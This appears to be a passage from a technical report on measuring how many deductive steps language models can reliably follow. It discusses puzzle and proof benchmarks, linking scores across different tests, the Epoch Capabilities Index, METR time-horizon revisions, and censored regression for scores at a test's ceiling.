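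Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this, and their revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. But the main failures were at smaller sizes. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the first error typically came around move 40. The models failed River Crossing with just three pairs. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the token limits and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. That might explain why some lists stop early, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the beginning.

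DeepRD is better suited to testing the output-limit explanation because its answers don't grow exponentially and every problem has a solution. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each response ended. V3 and GPT-4o sometimes ran out of tokens, but R1 and o3-mini rarely did, and their token use fell at the largest lookaheads. A model could still have stopped early, which would also explain the falling token use. But R1 overlooked links in its reasoning, and results on ordered chains were near-perfect, so output length is unlikely to have been the main problem.

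Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can fall steeply as disks are added, even without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with the same probability and solves 90% of the five-disk puzzles. By the independent-steps formula, it would solve 81% with six disks, 65% with seven, 42% with eight, 18% with nine and 3% with ten. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would show a sharp drop, although the model is equally reliable at every move. The number of moves is therefore a better scale than the number of disks.

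*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the number of moves directly by asking for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. It supplies the algorithm and labels the disks in random order so that memorised solutions don't help. Accuracy still collapses when c is large. Since the model is given the algorithm, the failures must come from executing it.

The number of moves a puzzle takes isn't a consistent measure of difficulty across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues think larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen fewer of them in training.

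### Results on 2026 models

There doesn't seem to be a published rerun of DeepRD on 2026 models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a rerun of Apple's puzzles. It covers nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping, and its models include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both now superseded. Accuracy again dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied by puzzle, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

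Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, and expect true step-by-step reasoning to decline gradually. But they also give a formula for Tower of Hanoi that treats steps as independent, and it predicts a steep drop in either case. The shape of the decline can't distinguish the two explanations unless problem size is measured on a scale proportional to the number of steps.

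*GraphNIAH*, from October 2026, is closer to DeepRD and shares an author with it. GraphNIAH's main depth experiment used low reasoning effort. Depth here is the number of papers on the path, so depth 32 means 31 links.

| Model | Accuracy at lower depths | Accuracy at depth 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83–87% (depths 4 to 16) | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% (depth 8) | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% (depth 4) | 52% |
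| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% (depth 4) | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models | 63–66% (depth 4) | 34–42% |

These scores combine yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and counting questions about how many papers are connected to a given one. Luna and the Qwen models never got a counting question right. If a third of the questions were counting questions, these models could score at most about 67%, so their 63–66% at depth 4 means they were nearly perfect on the other two types. Their real decline with depth is therefore steeper than the table shows. At depths 16 and 32, both GPT-5.6 models and the Qwen models answered "no" to almost every yes/no question and did no better than chance.

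In a separate experiment, more reasoning effort raised Luna's score from 38% to 48% but used eight times as many output tokens. It didn't reliably help the two other models tested. OpenAI and Google have both released newer flagship models since. The results also can't be compared with DeepRD's lookaheads of 100 to 200 because the texts are so long.

### Other designs

Several other tests can make harder questions, but most of them vary something other than proof depth.

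| Test | What it varies | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| MathGAP | Depth, width, shape of the proof, sentence order | No fixed limit |
| ZebraLogic | Number of houses and attributes | Six of each |
| ProofGrid | Type of proof task and logic | Problems of a few pages |
| ArgGYM | Several structural features at once | Level 15 |

MathGAP comes closest to testing for a depth trend. Opedal and colleagues found that models did worse on wider proofs than on deeper ones, where width is the number of statements at the bottom of the proof. The hardest proofs were nonlinear, meaning some steps combine two or more derived results, so a model has to retain one result while deriving another. OpenAI's o1 solved 5% of the hardest set and R1 solved 11%. Moving one sentence to the front of the text also lowered scores, especially when the sentence came from the middle. A tester who raises depth should therefore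 keep width, shape and sentence order fixed.

ZebraLogic (2025) uses logic-grid puzzles, in which clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" determine who lives where. Adding houses or attributes increases the number of possible arrangements, but strong clues may still allow a short proof.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduces ProofGrid, a collection of 15 tasks with deliberately short questions. The tasks include writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing steps, and some of the hardest remain unsolved by any model tested. The paper objects to very large puzzles because their solutions often repeat a single pattern and mostly test whether a model can keep track of where it is. This is a reasonable criticism of Tower of Hanoi, but following a long proof also requires keeping track of many results. ProofGrid's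 short questions also lack the adjustable depth needed to measure a trend.

Deveci and colleagues use 15 levels of difficulty in ArgGYM. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model they tested, solved 88.1% of the problems at levels 1 to 5 and 76.5% at levels 11 to 15. Each level changes several things, such as the length of a derivation and the number of competing arguments, so level 10 isn't twice as deep as level 5. ArgGYM can also generate training problems, and training on levels 1 to 12 raised a small model's score on levels 13 to 15 from 6% to 38%. Training on a generator's easier problems can thus help a model solve harder ones, so a model may have had such training even if its score doesn't drop suddenly above the levels it trained on.

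### Limits in practice

The first practical limit is the amount of text a model can read. If each rule takes about 15 tokens, a DeepRD problem with a lookahead of 800 and 16 branches takes at least 190,000 tokens. Some requests of this size were too large for the companies' servers, and Rameshkumar and colleagues left them out of the scores. With two branches, a context limit of a million tokens would allow a lookahead of about 33,000, but long before that depth, testers would struggle to tell reasoning errors from reading errors.

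Cost often limits the maximum depth further. One hundred questions of 200,000 tokens each add up to 20 million input tokens at a single depth, before counting output. This cost is why *GraphNIAH* has no result for GPT-5.6 Sol at depth 4. The adaptive search reduces cost because it rarely tests depths far beyond a model's ability.

Answers can also exceed the output budget. Asking only for the next step keeps answers shorter than asking for the full path, but makes guessing easier. The tester should record separately how often a model gives a wrong answer, runs out of tokens or gets a server error. Counting every unfinished answer as wrong gives the reliable depth within a stated budget. Leaving them out would inflate the score, because models tend to run out of tokens on harder questions.

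Long synthetic proofs are repetitive. DeepRD has eight ways of wording a rule, and every step uses the same form of inference. Its 1,000-link chains differ only in their names, wording and order. A generator that mixes several kinds of inference would give a broader test, provided the mix stays the same at every depth.

Finally, many of these puzzles are easy to solve with a program. A few lines of code can find a path through a graph of any size, so a model that can run code would have almost no depth limit. Rameshkumar and colleagues argue that their natural-language version is harder to solve this way, but a program can easily recognise its eight sentence patterns. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* assumes that a model can't build a proof-finding program during a task, which looks doubtful for models that can write large programs.

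It is safer to turn off code execution and check that no tools ran. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to measure reasoning rather than correct answers. Lawsen's 15-disk experiment measured whether models could provide a method. That is also useful to measure, but it doesn't show how many steps models can carry out themselves, so the two kinds of result belong in separate series.

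### Whether synthetic depth reflects real reasoning

Rameshkumar and colleagues tried to answer the objection that nobody needs to follow 500 rules about invented attributes. They measured lookahead in real data, including ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, and large graphs of citations and Wikidata facts. Most pairs of nodes had a low lookahead. In the Wikidata graph and in a combined set of 24 other graphs, about 99% of pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less. The 2025 reasoning models began to fail at roughly 100, so by this measure they could already handle nearly all such searches. The evidence on branching was less favourable, because some real nodes have thousands of outgoing links and DeepRD tests no more than 16 branches.

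By contrast, the median proof in NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs, was 16 lines long, and a quarter of the proofs had more than 32 lines. Accuracy on DeepRD's proof planning collapsed in this range. Taken at face value, this would mean that the models of 2025 failed at a depth that ordinary mathematics often reaches.

But a line of a proof isn't a round of search. Rameshkumar and colleagues justify the comparison by noting that in a rich logic, a solver can always derive more irrelevant statements, so a wrong path may never end. A mathematician can use the meaning of the problem and known theorems to choose which paths to try, but DeepRD removes such hints by using invented words. One line of a real proof may also contain several inferences, or cite a theorem that replaces hundreds of them.

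The researchers also tested models directly on NaturalProofs by changing one line of a proof, for example from "closed interval" to "open interval", and asking the models to find the mistake. Accuracy dropped abruptly as proofs got longer, but it also dropped on unaltered proofs, where models reported errors that the researchers hadn't introduced. Some of those errors may have been real, because the data is noisy. The experiment supports the claim that long proofs are harder to check, but it doesn't show that lookahead is the reason.

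Scores on abstract problems and on human mathematics can also differ widely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes that OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini was usually in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid's tasks, despite a reported score of 99.5% on the AIME 2025 competition. On one proof-writing task, it scored 6%, compared with 22% for o3. The paper interprets this as evidence that abstract problems reveal weaknesses that don't show up in competition scores. It could equally mean that success on abstract proofs isn't necessary for solving competition problems.

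Synthetic depth is best read as a measure of how far a model can follow unfamiliar rules without help from meaning or memory. To use it to predict performance on real proofs, researchers would need to test many models on both synthetic problems and real proofs, and check whether those with greater synthetic depth also handle longer real proofs. DeepRD's percentiles describe how complex real problems are, but they don't show whether synthetic depth predicts performance on them.

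## Joining results from different tests into one series

Deeper tests can measure models that score near the maximum on RuleTaker or PrOntoQA, but few older models have scores on them. A trend over several generations of models therefore usually has to combine scores from different tests. Published scores rarely overlap enough to make this easy. Deveci and Ataman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often report different tests, and that each company changes its selection from one model to the next. Sometimes a new version of a test replaces the old one, as MATH-500 replaced MATH. Even two scores reported under the same test name may come from quite different tests.

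### One dataset in five papers

ProofWriter is a good example. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) reports recent scores with and without a method meant to improve reasoning by adjusting a model's internal activations. The scores without the adjustment are more useful here. The table compares the paper's set-up with those of four papers from earlier sections.

| Source | Version | Questions | How the model answers |
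|---|---|---|---|
| Tafjord and colleagues, 2020 | Both | Depths 0 to 5 | Trained on the task, writes an answer and a proof |
| Olausson and colleagues, 2023 | Open-world | 360, depths 0 to 5 | Translates the text for a theorem prover |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Both | 3 steps | Written reasoning of up to 1,024 tokens, with no examples or three |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Both | Up to depth 5 | Directly, with no examples |
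| Canoğlu and Qara, 2026 | Open-world | 225, depths 1 to 5 | Label only, short written reasoning, or with a prover |

The number of worked examples in the prompt can decide which model looks better. These are the scores of three open-weight models from 2024 in the tests by Fang and colleagues:

| Model | Closed-world, no examples | Closed-world, three examples | Open-world, no examples | Open-world, three examples |
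|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.4% | 72.8% | 75.0% | 71.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 59.6% | 69.2% | 51.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 66.4% | 50.7% | 63.7% |

On the open-world questions, Gemma beats Phi-3 by 24 points without examples and loses by 2 with three.

Llama scores about 51% on both versions without examples, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the closed-world version has two possible answers and the open-world version has three. If the answers are equally common, correcting for guessing gives 3% on the closed-world questions and 26% on the open-world ones. The token limit can also lower scores, because Fang and colleagues count a response without an answer as wrong. That may be why the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.6% on the closed-world questions, which is below chance.

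Written reasoning can make a similar difference. When Canoğlu and Qara asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for short written reasoning instead of only a label, its score on the open-world questions rose from 53.3% to 72.9%. The same change slightly lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score, from 89.8% to 87.1%, so label-only scores can't be converted into scores with reasoning by adding a fixed number of points.

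Scores can also change with the wording of the prompt, as GPT-4's did on PrOntoQA, and with reasoning effort or access to tools such as code or a theorem prover. A tester who reuses published scores should record these conditions, the version of the dataset, the questions chosen and how unfinished answers were handled. If two scores differ in any of these respects, it's safest to keep them in separate series until someone has run at least a few models under both setups.

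### Putting two tests on one scale

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different exams. They solve it by linking, which means placing scores from different tests on one scale by means of shared test-takers or shared questions. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A common version is

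P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how quickly P rises with ability. (In earlier sections, b was the steepness of the depth curve.) A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% of the time if it is two units above. If guessing is possible, the formula describes accuracy corrected for guessing.

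The S-shaped depth curve is the special case of this formula in which θ = ln d50, b = ln d, and a is the steepness. Anyone who fits the depth curve therefore assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of depth.

P depends on θ and b only through their difference. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving a. If a tester fits the model to two tests separately, each test has its own zero point and unit.

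A model tested on both tests can be used to set a common zero point, because its ability should be the same on each. If its estimated ability is 1.5 on the first test and −0.5 on the second, adding 2 to every ability and difficulty on the second test makes the zero points match. Setting a common unit as well requires a second shared model with a different ability.

Shared questions can link two tests in the same way, since a question should be equally difficult in both. They are especially useful when the old models are no longer available, because no model has to take both tests. But they are of little use for linking if the newer models answer all of them correctly or have trained on them.

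### When the only shared model is near the ceiling

Suppose five generations of models come out a year apart. Generations 1 to 3 took a test limited to depth 5. Generations 3 to 5 took a deeper test with different wording, and each of its steps may be harder. To join the two series, the tester needs a conversion factor c, a model's reliable depth on the old test divided by its reliable depth on the new one. On the ability scale, ln c is the offset between the tests. The last column shows what the tester would find by rerunning the two oldest models. All depths are at the 50% level.

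| Generation | Old test | New test | Rerun on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | – | 2.4 |
| 3 | Above 5 (97% at depth 5) | 6 | – |
| 4 | – | 13 | – |
| 5 | – | 25 | – |

Before the reruns, only generation 3 had results on both tests. Its reliable depth on the new test is 6. On the old test, it scored 97% on 300 questions at depth 5, which is compatible with a reliable depth anywhere from 13 to 215, depending on the shape of the curve and on sampling error. Dividing by 6 gives a c between about 2 and 36. The doubling time between generations 2 and 3 could therefore be anywhere from two to eight months.

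A model near the ceiling is a poor link because each of its answers carries little information about its ability. In the item response formula, the information from one question is a²P(1 − P). When the model has a 97% chance of answering correctly, that is about a ninth of what it is at 50%.

The reruns fix this by giving generations 1 and 2 a reliable depth on both tests. Generation 1's reliable depth is 2.4 on the old test and 1.1 on the new one, a ratio of 2.2, and generation 2's ratio is 1.9. With 400 true/false questions at each depth, the margin of error on each reliable depth would be roughly ±10%, so the two ratios agree within error and c is about 2. Reliable depth on the new test grew from 2.4 to 6 between generations 2 and 3, which gives a doubling time of about nine months. Multiplying 6 by c puts generation 3's reliable depth on the old test at about 12, slightly below the lowest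 extrapolation.

Once the tester has rerun generations 1 and 2, all five models have a measured depth on the new test, so the tester can calculate the trend without the conversion factor. The factor is still useful for other models that took only the old test. If the two ratios had been 2 and 6, no single factor would have worked, and the tester would have needed more shared models to find out why.

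The reruns only work if the new test includes shallow questions. On a test that starts at depth 10, both older models would score near chance, and those scores would be as useless for linking the tests as scores at the ceiling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI benchmarks in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, launched it in 2025 with nearly 40 benchmarks and was using 41 by June 2026. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It treats each benchmark as if it were a single question and predicts a model's score from three numbers:

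expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI explains that a Bayesian fit estimates all three together from the scores alone, without using release dates. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets the scale's zero point and unit. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

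Slopes differ a lot between tests. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only in a narrow range of ECI scores.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This helps prevent the failure in the worked example, because generation 3's 97% wouldn't count towards the four. However, two sets of scores can still have too little data in common to be directly comparable. According to a third-party reference page, *Epoch AI*, this is true of the public index and an internal version that Anthropic built with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

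The index also can't fully correct for differences in test conditions. Epoch AI combines its own runs with results from independent leaderboards and developers, and it acknowledges that developers may report only their better results. It lists infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as future work. Because Epoch AI refits all the data together, a model's ECI can shift slightly when other models or benchmarks are added. A tester who uses ECI values should therefore take them all from the same release.

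It's also debatable whether one number can describe a model's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. A rise in ECI doesn't necessarily reflect deeper reasoning, since a model could gain points by getting better at programming while its deduction stayed the same.

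### From ability to a number of steps

An ECI of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular number of deductive steps. Epoch chose the values 130 and 150 for convenience, and says absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. To convert ECI values into numbers of steps, a tester would have to give deduction questions at several depths to models with known ECI values, and work out how difficulty on the ECI scale rises with depth.

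Suppose a model's ECI rises from 150 to 160. Its reliable depth has doubled if each doubling of depth adds 10 points of difficulty, but quadrupled if each doubling adds only 5. The index can't show which rate is right. A conversion from ECI to depth would also have to hold for models that gained their points in different ways, and for depths greater than any the tester had measured.

The relationship between depth and difficulty has to be measured because it may be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between METR software tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so in that range a small gain in ability produces a large increase in time horizon. If the difficulty of deduction were similarly flat from 6 to 12 steps, a slightly better model could double its reliable depth.

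Epoch offers a rough conversion from ECI scores to time horizons. When it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, but this may not hold for later models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

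The ECI is more useful for detecting changes of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of 130 and 150, but it assumes that a point means the same at both ends of the scale. It doesn't show that reliable depth also grew almost twice as fast.

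Direct contests between models avoid the ceiling, but they don't produce a number of steps either. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models at a time negotiate and vote each other out of a game. Each model has a skill λ, and its chance of winning is its λ divided by the sum of all the players' λ. GPT-5.5 had a skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 had 3.10, so GPT-5.5 should win about 64% of contests between them. The skills are relative, so multiplying them all by 100 would leave that 64% unchanged. They may also depend on who is playing, because models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer.

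### How METR's estimates changed with its tasks

METR's time horizons show what can happen to a real series when the test changes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a suite of 228 tasks in place of 170. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only five of those 31 have measured human times and the rest are estimates. METR lists 50% horizons on both suites for these seven models:

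| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but the estimates fell for the weakest models and rose for the stronger ones, so no single conversion factor fits. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives about 1.26 doublings on the new suite for each doubling on the old one, so the unit of the logarithmic scale changed as well as its zero point.

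The trend became steeper as a result. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts this as a drawback of improving the suite. The additional long tasks also made estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

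The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR carried over its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them. When METR reran both GPT-4 versions, their estimated horizons fell by a third or more. If the estimates for the three earlier models had also fallen, the doubling time for the whole period would have been shorter.

When METR changed its tasks, it also switched the software that runs its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizon with either system, for example 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concludes that the tasks and random variation caused most of the overall change. A tester who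 has to change both the questions and the prompt can use the same design.

Estimates can change even when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting, which had mistakenly included a penalty that the published method didn't describe. Anyone who copies numbers from such a series should note the versions of both the test and the analysis.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.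 Both the tasks and the models have changed since January, so a doubling time different from the earlier 131 days wouldn't by itself show that progress had sped up or slowed down.

### Rerunning older models

The best way to join two tests is to run older models on the new test, but this often becomes impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR ran an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. It's therefore worth running a new test on older models as soon as the test exists, even if nobody needs the results yet.

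A model that is still available may no longer behave as it did in the original test. Its developer may have changed the default reasoning effort or the output limit, or assigned the same name to a newer version. Canoğlu and Qara warn that their results may not be exactly reproducible because commercial models can change or disappear. A tester can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version and setting every option explicitly. The tester can also repeat part of the old test before using the model as a link. If the score has clearly changed, the model is no longer the same reference point.

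Open-weight models are better reference points because anyone can keep a copy of the files. Gemma 2 9B will still be available when the next deduction test appears, and its score on 3-step ProofWriter questions is far enough from both chance and 100% to be useful. The tester still has to save the prompt format and text-generation settings, and run the model correctly. METR says it has to find a provider with stable, correct inference before it can test an open-weight model.

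Using open-weight models to link two tests can also bias the conversion between them. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of these models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If a model used for the link had trained on the old test's questions, its measured reliable depth on that test would be too high, and so would the conversion factor. Suppose the model's true depths are 4 on the old test and 2 on the new one, but memorised answers raise its measured depth on the old test to 6. The conversion factor would then be 3 instead of 2, and newer models' depths would be 50% too high when converted to the old scale.

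The best protection is to use several open-weight models from different developers that score in the middle range on both tests, and to give them newly generated questions in the old format. If one model's ratio differs clearly from the others', the tester can check that model for contamination before deciding whether to leave it out.

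## Fitting the trend across model generations and stating its uncertainty

Once every model has a reliable depth on the same scale, the tester can fit a line to the logarithms of the depths and calculate a doubling time. The estimate can be badly wrong if some models exceed the test's depth limit, and it is very uncertain with only a few model generations.

Suppose five generations of models come out a year apart, with true reliable depths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so depth doubles every year. A tester who doesn't know this uses a test with a depth limit of 5. The test measures the first two generations correctly but shows only that the other three are above 5.

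### What the depth limit does to the slope

The tester might enter 5 for the last three generations. The base-2 logarithms of the five depths are then 1, 2, 2.32, 2.32 and 2.32, and the least-squares line through them rises by 0.30 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.4 years instead of 1 year. The plot would also show fast progress followed by a plateau, which readers could easily mistake for a real slowdown.

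Psychologists and medical researchers call this problem a ceiling effect. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a finding that it occurs in at least a quarter of some common word-list memory tests. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of the students' mood ratings after class were at the top of the scale. A standard model estimated that each extra point of mood before class was associated with 0.28 extra points afterwards, but a model that allowed for the ceiling estimated 0.63.

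The tester could instead drop the three generations above the limit. *Robustness of statistical methods* calls this truncation, as opposed to censoring, which keeps such values but records them at the limit. The two remaining points give the correct doubling time of one year, but a line fits any two points perfectly, so the tester can't check whether growth was exponential. Even if it was, with a ±10% margin of error on each depth, the doubling time could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.24 years.

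Dropping models can also bias the slope. A model whose true depth is right at the limit stays in the data only if it happens to score a little low, so the newest models that remain tend to look weaker than they are.

### Censored regression

A better method uses only what the test showed about three of the generations, which is that their depths are above 5. The usual choice is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin developed in 1958. It assumes that the logarithms of the true depths are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, around a straight line a + ct, where t is the release date and c is the number of doublings per year.

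For any candidate line, the tester then calculates how well it fits each model. A model with a measured depth d contributes the probability density at that depth:

(1/σ) × φ((log2(d) − a − ct)/σ)

A censored model contributes the probability of lying above the limit:

Φ((a + ct − log2(5))/σ)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. Multiplying the five contributions gives the line's likelihood, and the best estimate is the line with the highest likelihood.

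If σ = 0.5, a typical model is within a factor of about 1.4 of the trend. The line with a doubling time of one year then gives the third generation a 91% chance of exceeding 5, and the last two more than 99.9%. The flat line obtained by entering 5 gives the three generations chances of 26%, 47% and 70%, so it fits the results much worse.

The best-fitting line has a doubling time of about 0.9 years, which is close to the true value, but the 95% interval runs from 5 months to 3 years. The censored models rule out very slow growth but put almost no upper limit on how fast growth could be, because their depth is recorded only as above 5, and a depth of 1,000 would be recorded the same way.

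The interval also depends on σ, which the tester can't estimate from these data. Fitting σ along with the line would put the line exactly through the two measured points and shrink σ towards zero, because the density then increases without limit. The tester has to take σ from other tests or assume a value. With σ = 0.25, the interval would be 7 months to 2.1 years.

*Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* reaches a similar conclusion from simulated medical questionnaires. Simple Tobit models didn't fix the problem, and more elaborate ones worked only under specific assumptions. The paper recommends using a measure without a ceiling where possible, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios". Applied to reasoning depth, this recommendation means writing deeper questions.

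### Straight line, exponential or levelling off

The Tobit calculation also assumed that depth grows exponentially. Depth could instead rise by the same number of steps each year, or it could level off. These three curves all fit the results of the five-step test perfectly:

| Generation | Exponential | Straight line | Levelling off at 7 | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
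| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | Above 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 5.9 | Above 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 6.4 | Above 5 |
| 6 (prediction) | 64 | 12 | 6.6 | – |

Censored regression can fit any of the three curves, but it can't show which one is right. The interval it reports assumes that the chosen curve is correct.

A test with a depth limit of 20 would rule out some of these curves. The tester would measure depths of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The best straight line through these gives the first generation a depth of 0.6 instead of the measured 2, which is far outside the margin of error.

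A ceiling well above the measured depths is much harder to rule out. Suppose depth follows an S-shaped curve that starts at 2, almost doubles each year at first, and levels off at 300. The five generations would have depths of 2.0, 4.0, 7.8, 15.3 and 29.1. With a ±10% margin of error, the tester couldn't distinguish these from exponential growth through 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. But five years after the last generation, depth would be 1,024 on the exponential curve and 232 on the S-shaped one.

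### Evidence from curves fitted during training

The best available comparison of curve shapes for reasoning depth comes from the curriculum study by Huang and colleagues, who trained small models on problems of steadily increasing lookahead. They recorded the total training compute C at which each model mastered each lookahead L, and then fitted two curves:

Power law: L = a × C^p

Saturating exponential: L = Lmax × (1 − exp(−(C/C0)^k))

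The power law grows without limit, while the saturating exponential levels off at Lmax. To compare them, the researchers fitted both curves to the first 70% of each training run and used them to predict the rest. The table gives the typical prediction error in rounds of lookahead. Pythia is a family of research models of different sizes trained on the same data.

| Model | Lookahead reached | Error, power law | Error, saturating | Fitted ceiling (95% interval) |
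|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 51 (49–57) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 16.1 | 0.7 | 82 (78–83) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 235 (175–315) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 23.9 | 17.1 | 324 (304–404) |

The saturating curve predicted better in all four runs, but the errors within a run are not independent. A curve that is too high at one lookahead will usually be too high at the next. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared how well the curves predicted the number of training steps needed for each new lookahead, where errors carry over much less. The saturating curve predicted better on three models and tied on Pythia-2.8B. For Pythia-1.4B, the result was significant only when the split was at 70%.

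The slowdown is clear in the two smaller models. About 42% of Pythia-1.4B's compute went to raising its lookahead from 70 to 75. The ceilings are less certain, especially for models that were still far below them. Pythia-2.8B had reached only 57% of its fitted ceiling, and the interval for that ceiling spans almost a factor of two. Huang and colleagues add that the upper ends of the intervals for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-0.6B rise substantially when they allow for longer-lasting correlation between errors, so those upper ends are only indicative.

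These runs had between 46 and 244 data points each, while a trend across model generations may have five or ten. For Pythia-2.8B, 133 points were not enough to determine the ceiling, so a tester shouldn't expect to find one from so few models.

The study also can't show whether progress across generations will level off, because each curve follows a single model during training. A new generation is usually a different model, trained differently. The fitted ceiling rose from 51 to 235 across the three Pythia sizes, so a series of larger models could keep improving even if each one levelled off during training.

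Training methods matter too. Qwen3-0.6B had a fitted ceiling of about 120 when trained from random weights, compared with 324 when it started from pretrained weights. The pretrained model reached 244 with a curriculum that advanced one round of lookahead at a time. When the curriculum advanced eight rounds at a time, the model reached 256 with less than a fifth of the compute.

### Which models to include

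Developers release many versions of each model, and most can run at several levels of reasoning effort. *CurveShift* (2026) analyses 66 entries from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and notes that some are low, medium and high effort settings of one model. These entries are not independent, so the paper repeats the analysis with one unit per underlying model. Counting three settings of every model as separate models would make the margin of error about 1.7 times too small.

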